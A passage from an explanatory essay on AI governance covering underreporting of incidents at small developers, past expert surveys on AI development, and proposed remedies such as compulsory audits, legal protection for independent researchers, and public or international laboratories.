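Accidents at small groups are also less likely to become known. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. According to Stanford HAI, the database's editors review submissions that draw partly on journalism, which favours highly visible incidents and those covered by English-language media. An accident that would probably make the news if it happened at OpenAI might go unreported at a five-person company.

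How much it matters if overseers miss small groups depends on what those groups can build. At present they cannot afford to train a frontier model, so missing a few of them may do little harm. If dangerous models became cheap to train, or if small groups could make a powerful open-weight model dangerous by modifying it, supervising a few large companies would no longer be enough.

The policy conclusions of the 2020 survey fit a field that was partly concentrated and partly dispersed. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that policymakers focus on larger projects, because the largest were more than 100 times the size of the smallest. They considered the governance of companies an urgent problem and saw a smaller but important role for university review boards. They expected governments to act mainly as regulators, because they had found no large government projects. They also thought the concentration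 of projects in the United States and allied countries would help international policymaking. This last conclusion is less convincing now, since later research using Chinese sources found many more institutions in China.

Experts have also disagreed about which kind of developer would be most dangerous. Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in 2009, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. They asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a profit-focused company built the first AGI able to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The participants reached no consensus. Eleven were academics, only two were researchers at major corporations, and all answered long before large language models existed, so the survey is weak evidence about today's companies. Baum and colleagues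 also did not ask how the number of developers would affect the risk.

### Possible remedies

Compulsory audits, such as the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028, would give outsiders more information and bargaining power. A developer that disliked the results could not withdraw, as it could from a voluntary programme. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A government could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Audits would do little about the shortage of skilled people, and might make it worse at first by increasing demand.

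Legal protection would help researchers who work without a developer's invitation. A developer can close the account of someone who breaks its terms of service, even if that person is testing a model for dangerous behaviour. A law could protect researchers who test in good faith and report problems responsibly. This would reduce developers' power over critics with very little harm to the public. But it would help only with models that outsiders can already use, because it would not give researchers a right to see training data or unreleased models. The law would also need limits to stop criminals from claiming protection as researchers.

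Public laboratories would train and employ people who can check developers. A laboratory that only evaluates models, like Britain's institute, costs much less than one that builds them, and it does not add a competitor to the race. It still needs access to developers' models, so it would be more effective if it had a legal right to test them before release. A public laboratory that trained its own frontier model would learn more about how such models work. But it would count as another team in the race model, though it might care less about who wins.

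An international laboratory, in which several governments pooled their research, would most directly address the concern that competition leads teams to neglect safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and in their model a team with no rivals has no reason to neglect safety. A real laboratory would still have deadlines and a limited budget. If a major country stayed out, at least two teams would remain, possibly more hostile to each other than companies are now.

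Such a laboratory would also make outsiders more dependent on it, because they could not compare it with a rival or turn to another developer if it refused them access. The founding governments could reduce this problem by writing into the treaty a permanent right of entry for independent inspectors. They would have more power to insist on this before the laboratory existed than after it had become the only one with a frontier model.
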